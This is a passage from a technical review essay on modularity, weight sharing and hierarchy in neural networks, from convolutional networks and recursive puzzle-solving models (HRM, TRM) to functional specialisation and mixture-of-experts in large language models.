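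*Efficient And Robust Multi-Task Learning In The Brain With Modular Latent Primitives* (2021) builds networks from modules that have already learned basic patterns of activity, and trains them on new tasks with few changes to the weights. These networks learned new tasks more easily than networks trained in other ways, and their skills were more resistant to disturbance. The same modules can serve several tasks, whereas Korte and colleagues gave each task its own. Reusing modules lets knowledge carry over to later tasks, but this depends on whether the basic patterns suit those tasks.

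Networks can also retain old skills without clear modules. Yang and colleagues trained some of their networks on one task after another, using a method that discourages changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. These networks kept their old skills, but their units responded to more varied mixtures of tasks than units in networks trained on all the tasks together. In this respect, the units were closer to neurons recorded in monkey prefrontal cortex.

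That result seems to conflict with the finding that learning tasks gradually produces more modular networks, but one study measured the responses of single units and the other measured the strength of connections. Protecting the individual weights that matter for an old skill also lets a network keep that skill wherever those weights are, even without modules. Modules are another way to prevent interference, and they work particularly well when tasks are dissimilar and something indicates which task is under way.

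## Repetition and levels built into artificial networks

Besides adding modules to a network, designers can make it use the same weights in many places or arrange its computation in levels. They can then remove these features to see what each contributed.

### Convolution

A convolutional network processes images with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, often three by three, that covers one patch of the image at a time. The computer multiplies each pixel in the patch by the weight over it, adds the products, and moves the filter along by one pixel. If each row of a three-by-three filter is −1, 0, 1, the sum is 0 on a patch of uniform brightness and 3 on a patch with two dark columns (0) and a bright one (1) on the right. The filter therefore detects this kind of vertical edge wherever it occurs.

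In an image of eight by eight pixels, a three-by-three filter fits in 36 positions and so produces 36 outputs. The number of weights depends on how the designer wires them:

| Wiring | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Every output connects to every pixel | 64 × 36 = 2,304 |
| Every output connects to its own patch, with its own weights | 9 × 36 = 324 |
| Every output connects to its own patch, and all share the same weights | 9 |

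Using local patches cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 7, and sharing the weights cuts it by a further factor of 36. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a fully connected layer would need about 2.5 billion weights, while the shared filter would still need nine. Real networks use many filters, but the reduction remains large. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), Yann LeCun and colleagues trained an early convolutional network that had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 independent parameters.

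Another possible advantage of shared weights, according to Kvalsund and Lepperød, is that designers can add more copies of a part after training. For example, the same filter can scan a larger image, much as a pattern-generating genome can wire a larger network.

Convolutional networks also process their input in stages. Each layer applies its filters to the previous layer's output, so a unit after three layers of three-by-three filters depends on a seven-by-seven patch of pixels. The success of convolutional networks is therefore evidence for the combination of local connections, repetition and depth, not for repetition alone.

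### Learning the structure from images

In *Data-Driven Emergence of Convolutional Structure in Neural Networks* (2022), Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt trained fully connected networks to tell apart two kinds of artificial input, each with the same statistics at every position. Units learned local filters, each responding to a small area, and together these areas covered the whole input. The filters did not appear when the inputs had the same correlations between pairs of pixels but lacked more complex local structure, such as sharp edges. Training can therefore produce a convolution-like arrangement if the data have the right structure. However, each unit had to learn its own filter, whereas a convolutional network learns each filter once and applies it everywhere.

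In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues studied a network with less built-in structure than a convolutional network. Their vision transformer divides an image into square patches, and each patch can receive information from any other. The network has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours. Large vision transformers did worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, but better after training on about 300 million images.

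The extra images made up for the vision transformers' missing preference for nearby pixels. This result does not show that networks can do without repetition, because vision transformers still use the same weights for every patch. *Scaling MLPs* (2023), by Gregor Bachmann, Sotiris Anagnostidis and Thomas Hofmann, tested networks with neither convolution nor weights shared between patches. After training on millions of other images, these networks reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the small images of CIFAR-10 but remained far behind the best networks on ImageNet.

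Built-in locality does not seem to hold networks back when data are plentiful. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, and the networks performed as well as vision transformers with similar computing budgets. Both designs were still in use in 2025. In *DINOv3*, Oriane Siméoni and colleagues trained their largest network, a transformer, on about 1.7 billion images and trained smaller convolutional networks to imitate it.

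### When examples are scarce

Recent work on puzzles shows that the best wiring depends on the task. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) compared two ways of passing information between the cells of a grid, using a small network called the Tiny Recursive Model. One way gives every pair of positions its own weight. The other is attention, the method used in transformers, which applies the same weights at every position and calculates the strength of each link from the contents of the two cells.

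The tests included Sudokus, mazes and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of ARC-AGI-1.

| Puzzle | Separate weights for each pair of positions | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (9 × 9) | 87.4% | 74.7% |
| Maze (30 × 30) | 0.0% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (up to 30 × 30) | 29.6% | 44.6% |
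| ARC-AGI-2 (up to 30 × 30) | 2.4% | 7.8% |

A grid of 81 cells needs 6,561 weights to link every pair of positions, and a grid of 900 cells needs 810,000. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that this excess capacity is part of the problem on large grids. The rules of the puzzle may also matter. In Sudoku, the same cells always share a row, column or box, so a fixed weight for each pair makes sense, but in a maze the useful links depend on where the walls are.

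Designers can also teach a symmetry through examples, by adding transformed copies of each puzzle to the training data. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary transformer trained with rotated, flipped and recoloured copies solved about 21 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. This matched the score of a network that Isaac Liao and Albert Gu had created with the puzzles' symmetries built into its design. The comparison is uneven, because Liao and Gu's network learned each puzzle separately, while the transformer trained on hundreds of them together. In both cases, the designers had to know the symmetries in advance.

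Adding transformed copies of training examples does harm if the assumed symmetry is wrong. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found such an error in the maze data. Many mazes have several shortest paths, and the program that made the puzzles chose one by a fixed rule. Flipping a maze and its path together produces a valid path, but often not the one the rule would choose. The Tiny Recursive Model solved 84.6 per cent of test mazes when trained without transformed copies and only 11.7 per cent when trained with these faulty ones. When Glass and colleagues reapplied the rule to each transformed maze, the model solved up to 94.5 per cent.

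### A fast module and a slow one

Wang and colleagues mainly studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has two modules that work at different speeds. They based it on the observation that higher areas of the brain tend to combine information over longer periods than lower ones. The slow module sets the context for the fast one, so the hierarchy is one of control rather than of small modules making up larger ones.

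The fast module has a state z_L and the slow module a state z_H, each a large set of numbers. For a puzzle x, the updates are

- at every step: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)
- once every T steps: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

and the network reads its answer from z_H. Wang and colleagues argue that an ordinary recurrent network settles into a stable state too soon, after which further steps change little. In HRM, each update of the slow module gives the fast one a new context, so its activity starts to change again.

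The whole process then repeats in an outer loop for up to 16 passes, and training corrects the answer after each pass. In the main experiments, each pass ran the two four-layer modules a combined six times, which made 24 layers of computation per pass and 384 over 16 passes. The network had only 27 million weights.

HRM solved 55 per cent of a very difficult Sudoku test set after training on 1,000 puzzles and shuffled copies of them, and it solved 74.5 per cent of the mazes. An ordinary transformer of the same size solved no Sudokus or mazes. HRM scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, while the transformer scored 21 and 0 per cent. Wang and colleagues also report almost perfect accuracy on Sudoku, but that network trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

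They compared HRM with the brain by measuring how many independent directions each module's activity used. Their measure was the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of activity along one direction. If activity varies equally along four directions, PR is 4, and if nearly all the variation is along one, PR is close to 1. After training, PR was about 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one. Before training, it was about 41 for both. Higher areas of the mouse cortex also have a higher PR than lower ones. So the two modules did come to work differently, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. It doesn't show that the difference helped HRM solve puzzles.

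### Levels or repeated refinement?

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, examined this question in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It first tested HRM on puzzles that were not publicly available, where HRM scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. It then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM on ARC-AGI-1, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also used more computation, which might explain part of the gap.

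The outer loop had a much larger effect. Allowing one refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both used only one pass to answer the test puzzles.

ARC Prize also found that HRM depended heavily on training for the particular puzzles in the test. It trained on their worked examples, though not their test answers, and needed a learned code for each puzzle. Removing all other puzzles from the training data lowered its score only from 41 to 31 per cent. The results are therefore weak evidence about general reasoning.

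*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), by Renee Ge, Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio, tested the hierarchy more directly. They removed the slow module, doubled the fast one to eight layers, and updated it at every step. The resulting model performed about as well as the original. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) raises further doubt about whether the slow module acts as a planner, reporting that HRM tends to stay at the first stable state it reaches, even when that state gives a wrong answer.

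### One small network used many times

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, replaces HRM's two modules with one two-layer network. It keeps two states, which she interprets as the current answer, y, and working notes, z. The network updates the notes six times and then the answer once, and it runs this cycle three times in each pass of the outer loop. One pass therefore applies the same two layers 21 times, for a depth of 42 layers. TRM reuses its weights at successive steps, much as a convolutional network reuses them at successive positions.

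With 5 to 7 million weights, and with the wiring that suited each puzzle, TRM outperformed HRM on all four sets. Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one feature at a time and measured accuracy on Sudoku:

| Version of TRM | Accuracy on Sudoku |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
| Four layers, with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
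| One state | 71.9% |
| Training corrects only the last update of each state | 56.5% |

A separate state for the answer helped, but a separate network for each level did not. The largest effect came from the training method used to trace errors back through the repeated steps. HRM used the restricted method in the last row, so TRM's advantage over HRM does not show that hierarchy is harmful. TRM also keeps one feature of HRM's hierarchy, since its answer changes more slowly than its notes.

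Using one network instead of two also halves the number of weights, which can reduce overfitting when there are only 1,000 original puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared shared and separate designs with the same number of weights. Sharing worked better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules had a small advantage on Sudoku and the Game of Life. The two were nearly equal on arithmetic.

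### Different speeds without separate levels

Glass and colleagues removed TRM's second state as well. In their model each number s in the single state changes according to

s ← (1 − a)s + a·o,

where o is the network's latest output and a is a fixed rate. When a = 1, s keeps only the latest output. At the slowest rate, a = 1/49, an output still has 54 per cent of its original weight after 30 more updates. The rates are spread between these extremes, and the network reads its answer only from the slower half of the state.

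At its best, this model scored 92.1 per cent on Sudoku, compared with 88.3 per cent for a TRM that the researchers trained themselves. It also scored higher on a set of six kinds of pencil puzzle (84.7 against 76.3 per cent) and about the same on mazes. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 50 per cent, 5.4 percentage points above the published result for TRM.

Removing the averaging, so that every part of the state changed completely at each step, reduced final accuracy on Sudoku from 91.2 to 55 per cent. A single intermediate rate gave 81.9 per cent. So a network can do without separate fast and slow modules, but on this task a range of rates gave accuracy about nine points higher than a single rate. This result gives some support to one of the ideas that HRM took from the brain. The researchers reported this test only for Sudoku, with two runs of each version, so it is unclear how far the benefit extends.

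Repetition itself is harder to remove without hurting performance. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five designs over 16 refinement steps. HRM and two recurrent transformers steadily corrected their mistakes, while an ordinary transformer and an older kind of network still got more than 30 cells wrong per puzzle.

The evidence from language models is mixed. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports that HRM's design outperformed other recurrent designs when trained on text. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) argues that such comparisons also changed other features, such as depth or the amount of computation. Its own test added a second state and a slower update schedule while keeping the number of weights and the training budget the same. Scores rose by more than a point on three benchmarks, fell by more than a point on three, and fell substantially on a set of mathematics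 problems. But both levels used the same module, so the test does not show whether separate modules would help.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The puzzle experiments compare networks by their scores, but two networks can produce the same outputs in very different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies this with small networks that each draw one picture. Like HyperNEAT's pattern-generating functions, these networks take coordinates as input, but they return a pixel's colour instead of a connection's weight.

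Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm made altered copies of the networks that generated them. Users had no fixed goal and could choose whatever looked interesting. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layers, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures looked identical.

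Each unit in such a network has an activity level for every pixel, so researchers can also display its activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones, and some units corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, the units showed irregular patterns, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

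Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened or closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. Most changes preserved the overall symmetry. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that had no obvious meaning.

A simpler picture shows why this can happen. Suppose that brightness depends only on the distance from a central line at x = 0. One network calculates |x| once and multiplies it by a weight w. Another calculates the two sides separately, as a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x). If a = b = w, they draw the same picture. Changing w alters both sides together because the first network reuses one part for both. Changing a alters only the right side, because the second network has learned the same thing separately for each side.

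Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured when it splits one concept into disconnected pieces like this, and entangled when changing one feature also changes others that should be independent. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce representations with both faults, and that these faults make it harder for networks to generalise, create and learn new things. They also checked whether choosing different directions in the space of activity would reveal hidden order in the trained network, as it had in Saha and colleagues' experiments, but the disorder remained.

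### Why the evolved network was more orderly

The skull image's ancestors were symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull, so later changes could build on that symmetry. The other network was trained directly on the finished picture, and nothing in that training favored learning symmetry first. The evolutionary algorithm also started with small networks and gradually enlarged them. But evolution alone does not seem to be enough. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used the same algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals.

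Human choice may also have favoured orderly networks. People tend to like symmetric pictures, and a network whose offspring are all distorted gives a user few good pictures to choose from. Picbreeder therefore selected, in effect, for networks that produce sensible variations. Gradient descent rewarded only an exact copy of one picture, which contains no information about how the image should vary, such as whether a skull should be able to wink.

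Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wiring contributes in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. When they kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network but trained new weights by gradient descent, the units became partly symmetric. They also started with a dense network, repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, and retrained it. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights did not have this effect, so sparsity alone was not enough. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number differed from picture to picture.

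Do and colleagues scored a network by the share of its weights that they could change without making the picture unrecognisable to an AI model. This measures reuse imperfectly, because a weight that barely affects the picture would also count towards the score.

### Do large models have the same problem?

Results from networks that each draw a single picture may not apply to large models. A language model learns from many varied examples, and a rule that works for all of them may be easier to learn than a separate solution for each. Unlike the drawing networks, transformers also share weights between positions. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data or a different design might lead a network to unify its fragments, but they expect the problem to persist where examples are scarce, such as at the frontiers of knowledge.

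Their evidence from large models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. This fits the idea that it had no single procedure for addition, though inconsistent answers can have other causes. GPT-4 did not make the mistake, but it may still lack a single procedure, since the skull experiment showed that correct outputs can come from a disorderly representation. Looking inside a network gives better evidence, and Csordás and colleagues had already found smaller networks that learned addition separately for different inputs.

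Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to make gradient descent produce more regular representations. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activity and penalised the first whenever the compression was poor. This measure of regularity is close to Lipson's definition of regularity as compressibility. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly developed more symmetric units, although results varied between runs and the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate.

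They also tested a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96. The transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Networks often memorise such problems long before they can solve new ones. The transformer took a median of 98,000 training steps to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the other half with ordinary weight decay, and 8,000 with the most effective version of the new penalty.

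Part of this benefit may come simply from restricting the transformer's activity, since in some versions a second network with fixed random weights also helped, reducing the median to 33,000 steps in the best case. The penalty requires extra computation at every step, so the saving in time is smaller than in steps. The experiment shows that encouraging regularity can speed up generalisation, but not that generalisation requires it, because the ordinary transformer eventually solved the new problems in all eight runs.

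## Functional specialisation in large language models

Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in large amounts of text. Their training does not penalise activity for using energy and usually does not explicitly reward forming modules, so they are a useful test for theories of modularity. If a language model develops a division between language and reasoning like the one in the human brain, the need to save energy cannot be the reason.

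Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of repeated blocks. In each block, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The blocks share a layout but have different weights. A standard transformer therefore has repetition and a series of processing stages, but no part reserved for grammar or arithmetic.

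### Finding the neurons behind each task

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Pengrui Han, Jacob Andreas, Evelina Fedorenko and Andrea Gregor de Varda looked for such a division in six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. In people, each of these domains draws on a different brain network, although many of the individual tasks had never been checked with brain scans.

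Each task consisted of minimal pairs, or pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. For example, the correct next word is "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table". One arithmetic pair used 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. One physical pair described a rubber duck dropped into a bath and an iron chain dropped into a swimming pool, and the model had to predict "floats" or "sinks". The analysis kept only pairs in which the model got both answers right.

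A method called attribution patching then estimated how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the answer. A neuron's score is

(z_original − z_alternative) × ∂M/∂z,

where z is its activity on each prompt and M measures how strongly the model favours the right answer over the alternative. Suppose a neuron's activity is 2 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and each extra unit of activity raises M by 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron with the same difference in activity but no effect on M scores zero, so it isn't enough for a neuron to respond to plurals. The formula treats each neuron's effect as a straight line, which is only approximately right, but it can score more than a million neurons at once.

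For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. A clustering program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

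If each task has 1,311 neurons, an overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two tasks share about 300 of them, and 3.0 per cent means that they share about 76. Two random sets of this size from the smallest model would share about one neuron. The domains are therefore distinct but far from completely separate.

The neurons for all four domains lay mostly in the same middle and late layers, although language neurons also appeared in early ones. The neurons formed functional groups without occupying separate regions, as units do in some smaller networks trained on many tasks. The experiment did not measure how densely the neurons in each group connect to one another, so it is evidence of functional modularity but not of modular wiring.

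### What happens when the neurons change

To test whether these neurons mattered, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and changed their activity while the model performed another. They gave each neuron the activity it would have had on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The pattern held in all six models, but it varied between domains:

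| Domain of the neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

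The difference in lost accuracy was not statistically significant for social reasoning, so its separation is less certain than that of language.

Replacing activity in this way could miss some shared neurons. A neuron might be essential for reading an arithmetic problem but have the same activity for 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. Swapping the two values would then change nothing, so the neuron would appear irrelevant to arithmetic. The researchers addressed this in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, by setting neurons to zero or to their average activity instead. Doing this to the language neurons still lowered scores in the other domains by less than one point.

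These tests also suggest that the 25.9-point figure overstates how much the models depend on their top neurons, because activity from the alternative prompt pushes a model towards the wrong answer. The neurons are specialised, but a model can usually answer correctly without them. When the researchers used average activity instead in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy within the domain fell by 8.0 points for formal reasoning and 6.2 for language, but by less than 2 for physical and social reasoning.

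Specialisation was also weaker outside the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. When the researchers kept the top 5 per cent, the sets overlapped only 1.4 times as much within domains as between them, compared with about four times in the main analysis. Larger sets overlap more by chance, which explains some of the decline. But changing the top 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B reduced accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. Many of the less specialised neurons must therefore matter to several kinds of task.

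### Could the prompts explain the result?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, which could explain why they share neurons. Physical problems, for example, mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues therefore grouped the tasks once by neuron overlap and again by the similarity of their prompts, and compared each grouping with the four domains on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while grouping by the best of four measures of word or sentence meaning scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than expected from the similarity of their prompts.

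Shared formats are another possible cause. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same prompt template, with two solved examples before the problem, and three of the social tasks used a similar one. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that format can affect which neurons matter. For material on the same subject, the important neurons for multiple-choice questions and for ordinary text overlapped by 35 per cent. Two sets from the same format overlapped by more than 60 per cent. They used other models and another way of scoring neurons, so these figures don't show how much format contributed to the four domains. Format is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the arithmetic tasks included both symbols and words.

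As a further control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It answered 77 per cent of the language pairs correctly but only 3 to 9 per cent of the reasoning pairs. The reasoning scores were below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because GPT-2 tended to favour the same answer for both prompts in a pair, which guarantees that one is wrong. Its top neurons were divided between language and everything else, but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

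This is good evidence that the method doesn't find four groups in every model that processes these prompts. But we would not expect to find neurons for solving a problem in a model that cannot solve it, so the comparison doesn't show that separating the neurons makes a model better at reasoning. GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. Following one large model through training would be more informative, because it could show whether specialisation appears before, with or after each ability.

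### Other methods give less tidy results

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for brain-like systems with the test that Fedorenko and her co-workers had used on people. They compared each unit's response to 240 sentences with its response to 240 strings of meaningless words, then set to zero the 1 per cent of units with the largest difference in favour of sentences. This severely damaged language in all ten models tested, and most could no longer continue "The quick brown fox" sensibly. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect.

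The results for reasoning were mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social reasoning units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Disabling the reasoning units had the expected effect in only three of ten models, and disabling the social reasoning units did so in only four. None of these models had more than 13 billion parameters, so specialised reasoning systems might exist only in larger ones.

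Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested whether the units that respond most strongly to a task are the ones that matter most for performing it. In 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters, these units were no more important than randomly chosen ones. On one set of mathematics problems, disabling the least responsive units did more damage than disabling the most responsive. Units selected by the arithmetic comparison also mattered more for social reasoning than units selected by the social comparison.

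These findings don't directly contradict the 46-task experiment, because a unit can respond strongly to a problem without affecting the answer. Attribution patching measures both the unit's response and its effect on the answer. The earlier comparisons also used few examples, with only ten stories of each kind for social reasoning. Still, the different results show that evidence for separate reasoning systems depends on how researchers look for them.

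Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, searched five models for the smallest set of connections that could reproduce at least 85 per cent of a model's performance on a task. They did this for five tasks concerning the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five concerning its use, such as recalling a country's capital. The median overlap between the sets of connections was 15 per cent for two form tasks and 11 per cent for a form task and a use task, so there was no sign of a single language network.

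The division was clearer when the researchers ran one task using only another task's connections. On a scale where 1 would match the full model, the median score was 0.11 between form tasks and 0.14 between use tasks. Between a form task and a use task, it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction. All these scores are low, but two tasks can therefore use mostly different connections and still have something in common.

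The degree of separation also depends on which tasks researchers compare. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues found that different kinds of grammatical agreement shared units in seven models. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that models integrate reasoning about other minds with pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker intends). Pragmatic reasoning involves both language and social understanding, so the boundary between the two may be less clear than the choice of 46 tasks suggests.

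### The argument from convergence

Han and colleagues conclude that modularity may be a general principle of how intelligent systems tend to be organised, because brains and language models arose through very different processes but both developed specialised systems for similar domains. Similarly, bats and birds evolved wings separately, which suggests that wings are a good solution for flying.

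The two cases are not fully independent, because the models learned from text that people wrote. Mathematics textbooks, novels and computer programs differ partly because people treat these subjects differently, and a model that learns to predict such text may acquire the same divisions. The controls for prompt similarity show that shared vocabulary is not the whole explanation, but they cannot remove human influence from the training data. Evidence from a capable system that learned without human text or human-designed tasks would be stronger.

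The six models also provide less evidence than six independent cases would. They come from different companies and research groups, but all are transformers trained to predict similar kinds of text. Their agreement shows that the result is reliable for this kind of model, but it is weaker evidence about artificial networks in general.

The experiment provides better evidence against the idea that specialisation requires a penalty on energy use. Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation arises because different computations would otherwise interfere. To predict the end of a detective novel, for example, a model may have to follow the grammar, infer a suspect's motive and work out where a bullet could have travelled. Separate neurons could keep these calculations from disrupting one another and reduce interference during learning.

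Meng, Tang and Wong (2026), in *CORTEX*, give a formula for interference during learning. For a single weight and two equally common subjects, it reduces to

change in loss for subject 1 ≈ −η g₁(g₁ + g₂)/2,

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two subjects' losses and η is the step size. If g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 1, the loss for subject 1 falls by η. If g₁ = 1 and g₂ = −2, it rises by η/2, so a training step that helps subject 2 makes the model worse at subject 1.

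CORTEX uses these gradients to form modules during training. It assigns a group of weights mainly to a shared module when several subjects change the group in similar ways, and mainly to one subject's own module when that subject dominates. Meng and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 32 billion parameters. It gave the best accuracy on all six artificial tasks and was best or competitive on real text. These results are some evidence that specialisation can improve a large model, but the method needs a subject label for every training example.

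### Mixture-of-experts models

Some language models have separate parts by design. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in a block with several smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The output is

y = Σ g_i E_i(x),

where x is the token's current representation, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i is the weight that the router gives it. The sum includes only the chosen experts. If a block has 128 experts and the router chooses eight, the model does only a sixteenth of the computation that using all of them would take.

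Nobody assigns subjects such as medicine or law to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, despite their name. The router and the experts are trained together, usually with an added penalty that spreads tokens evenly among the experts. Without this penalty, a few experts tend to receive most of the tokens and the rest learn little, much like the rarely used modules in smaller networks.

Researchers disagree about how far experts specialise. Do, Le and Tran argue in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) that some experts specialise in broad subjects. In each of ten models, they picked one expert that seemed important for mathematics and tripled the weight the router gave it. Scores on a sample of mathematics questions rose in all ten, by 3 to 45 per cent. This shows that giving one expert more influence can help with mathematics, but not that the expert does only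 mathematics or that the model depends on it. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) instead describes a "standing committee" of experts that models use across many subjects.

Experts may instead specialise in narrower operations. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to describe hundreds of experts from the text that activated them. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They also found that single neurons in experts identified concepts, such as parts of speech, more reliably than single neurons in ordinary models. The difference was largest in models that used the smallest fraction of their experts for each token. But they tested each expert only on tokens that the router had already sent to it, which may have made the concepts easier to tell apart.

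Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found in *RouterInterp* that one expert often handles several unrelated subjects. For each expert, they identified the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted the features for all the experts into about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert had a single subject, its 20 features would fall into one group. If the features were random, they would fall into about 50 × [1 − (49/50)^20] = 16.6 groups. The average was 11.3 in one model and 10.8 in another, so the experts were more coherent than chance but far from having one subject each.

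Grouping unrelated features in one expert could be useful because they rarely occur in the same passage. An expert can handle features of both recipes and legal contracts, for example, with little interference. Lasy and colleagues add that the penalty for using experts unevenly may encourage this arrangement. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to use them all evenly.

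Zhou and colleagues reconcile much of this evidence by looking at individual neurons inside the experts. In six models, they identified the 6.25 per cent of neurons that contributed most to each kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or computer code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. An expert typically contained neurons for several kinds of text, but some kinds had more neurons there than expected, and the router tended to send those kinds of text to that expert. Functions are therefore partly localised, but their boundaries do not match those between experts.

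### Cheaper computation or better generalisation?

Herbst and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts models are popular mainly because they save computation. Such a model can store more information without using all its parameters for every token. This is an advantage of modular design, but it doesn't show that modules help a model reason or handle unfamiliar problems.

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) added experts while keeping the number of parameters used for each token fixed. Memorisation kept improving, but reasoning levelled off. They also proved that models with experts of a certain width cannot solve some problems about graphs (networks of points and links), however many experts they have, although an ordinary model that is only slightly wider can. Adding experts may therefore not help when a calculation is too large for any one of them.

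*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that memorisation improved as total parameters grew, while reasoning depended on the amount of training data per parameter. Among models that predicted their training text equally well, those that did more computation per token reasoned better. Adding experts without increasing data or active computation therefore helps a model store facts but does not reliably improve its reasoning.

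These experiments tested ordinary experts, which often have mixed functions, so clearer specialisation might still help. Han and colleagues cite later work in which Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues trained experts to specialise like human brain networks. The resulting models reasoned as well as before and were easier to interpret and steer, which is useful but not evidence of better generalisation.

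### The argument from scale

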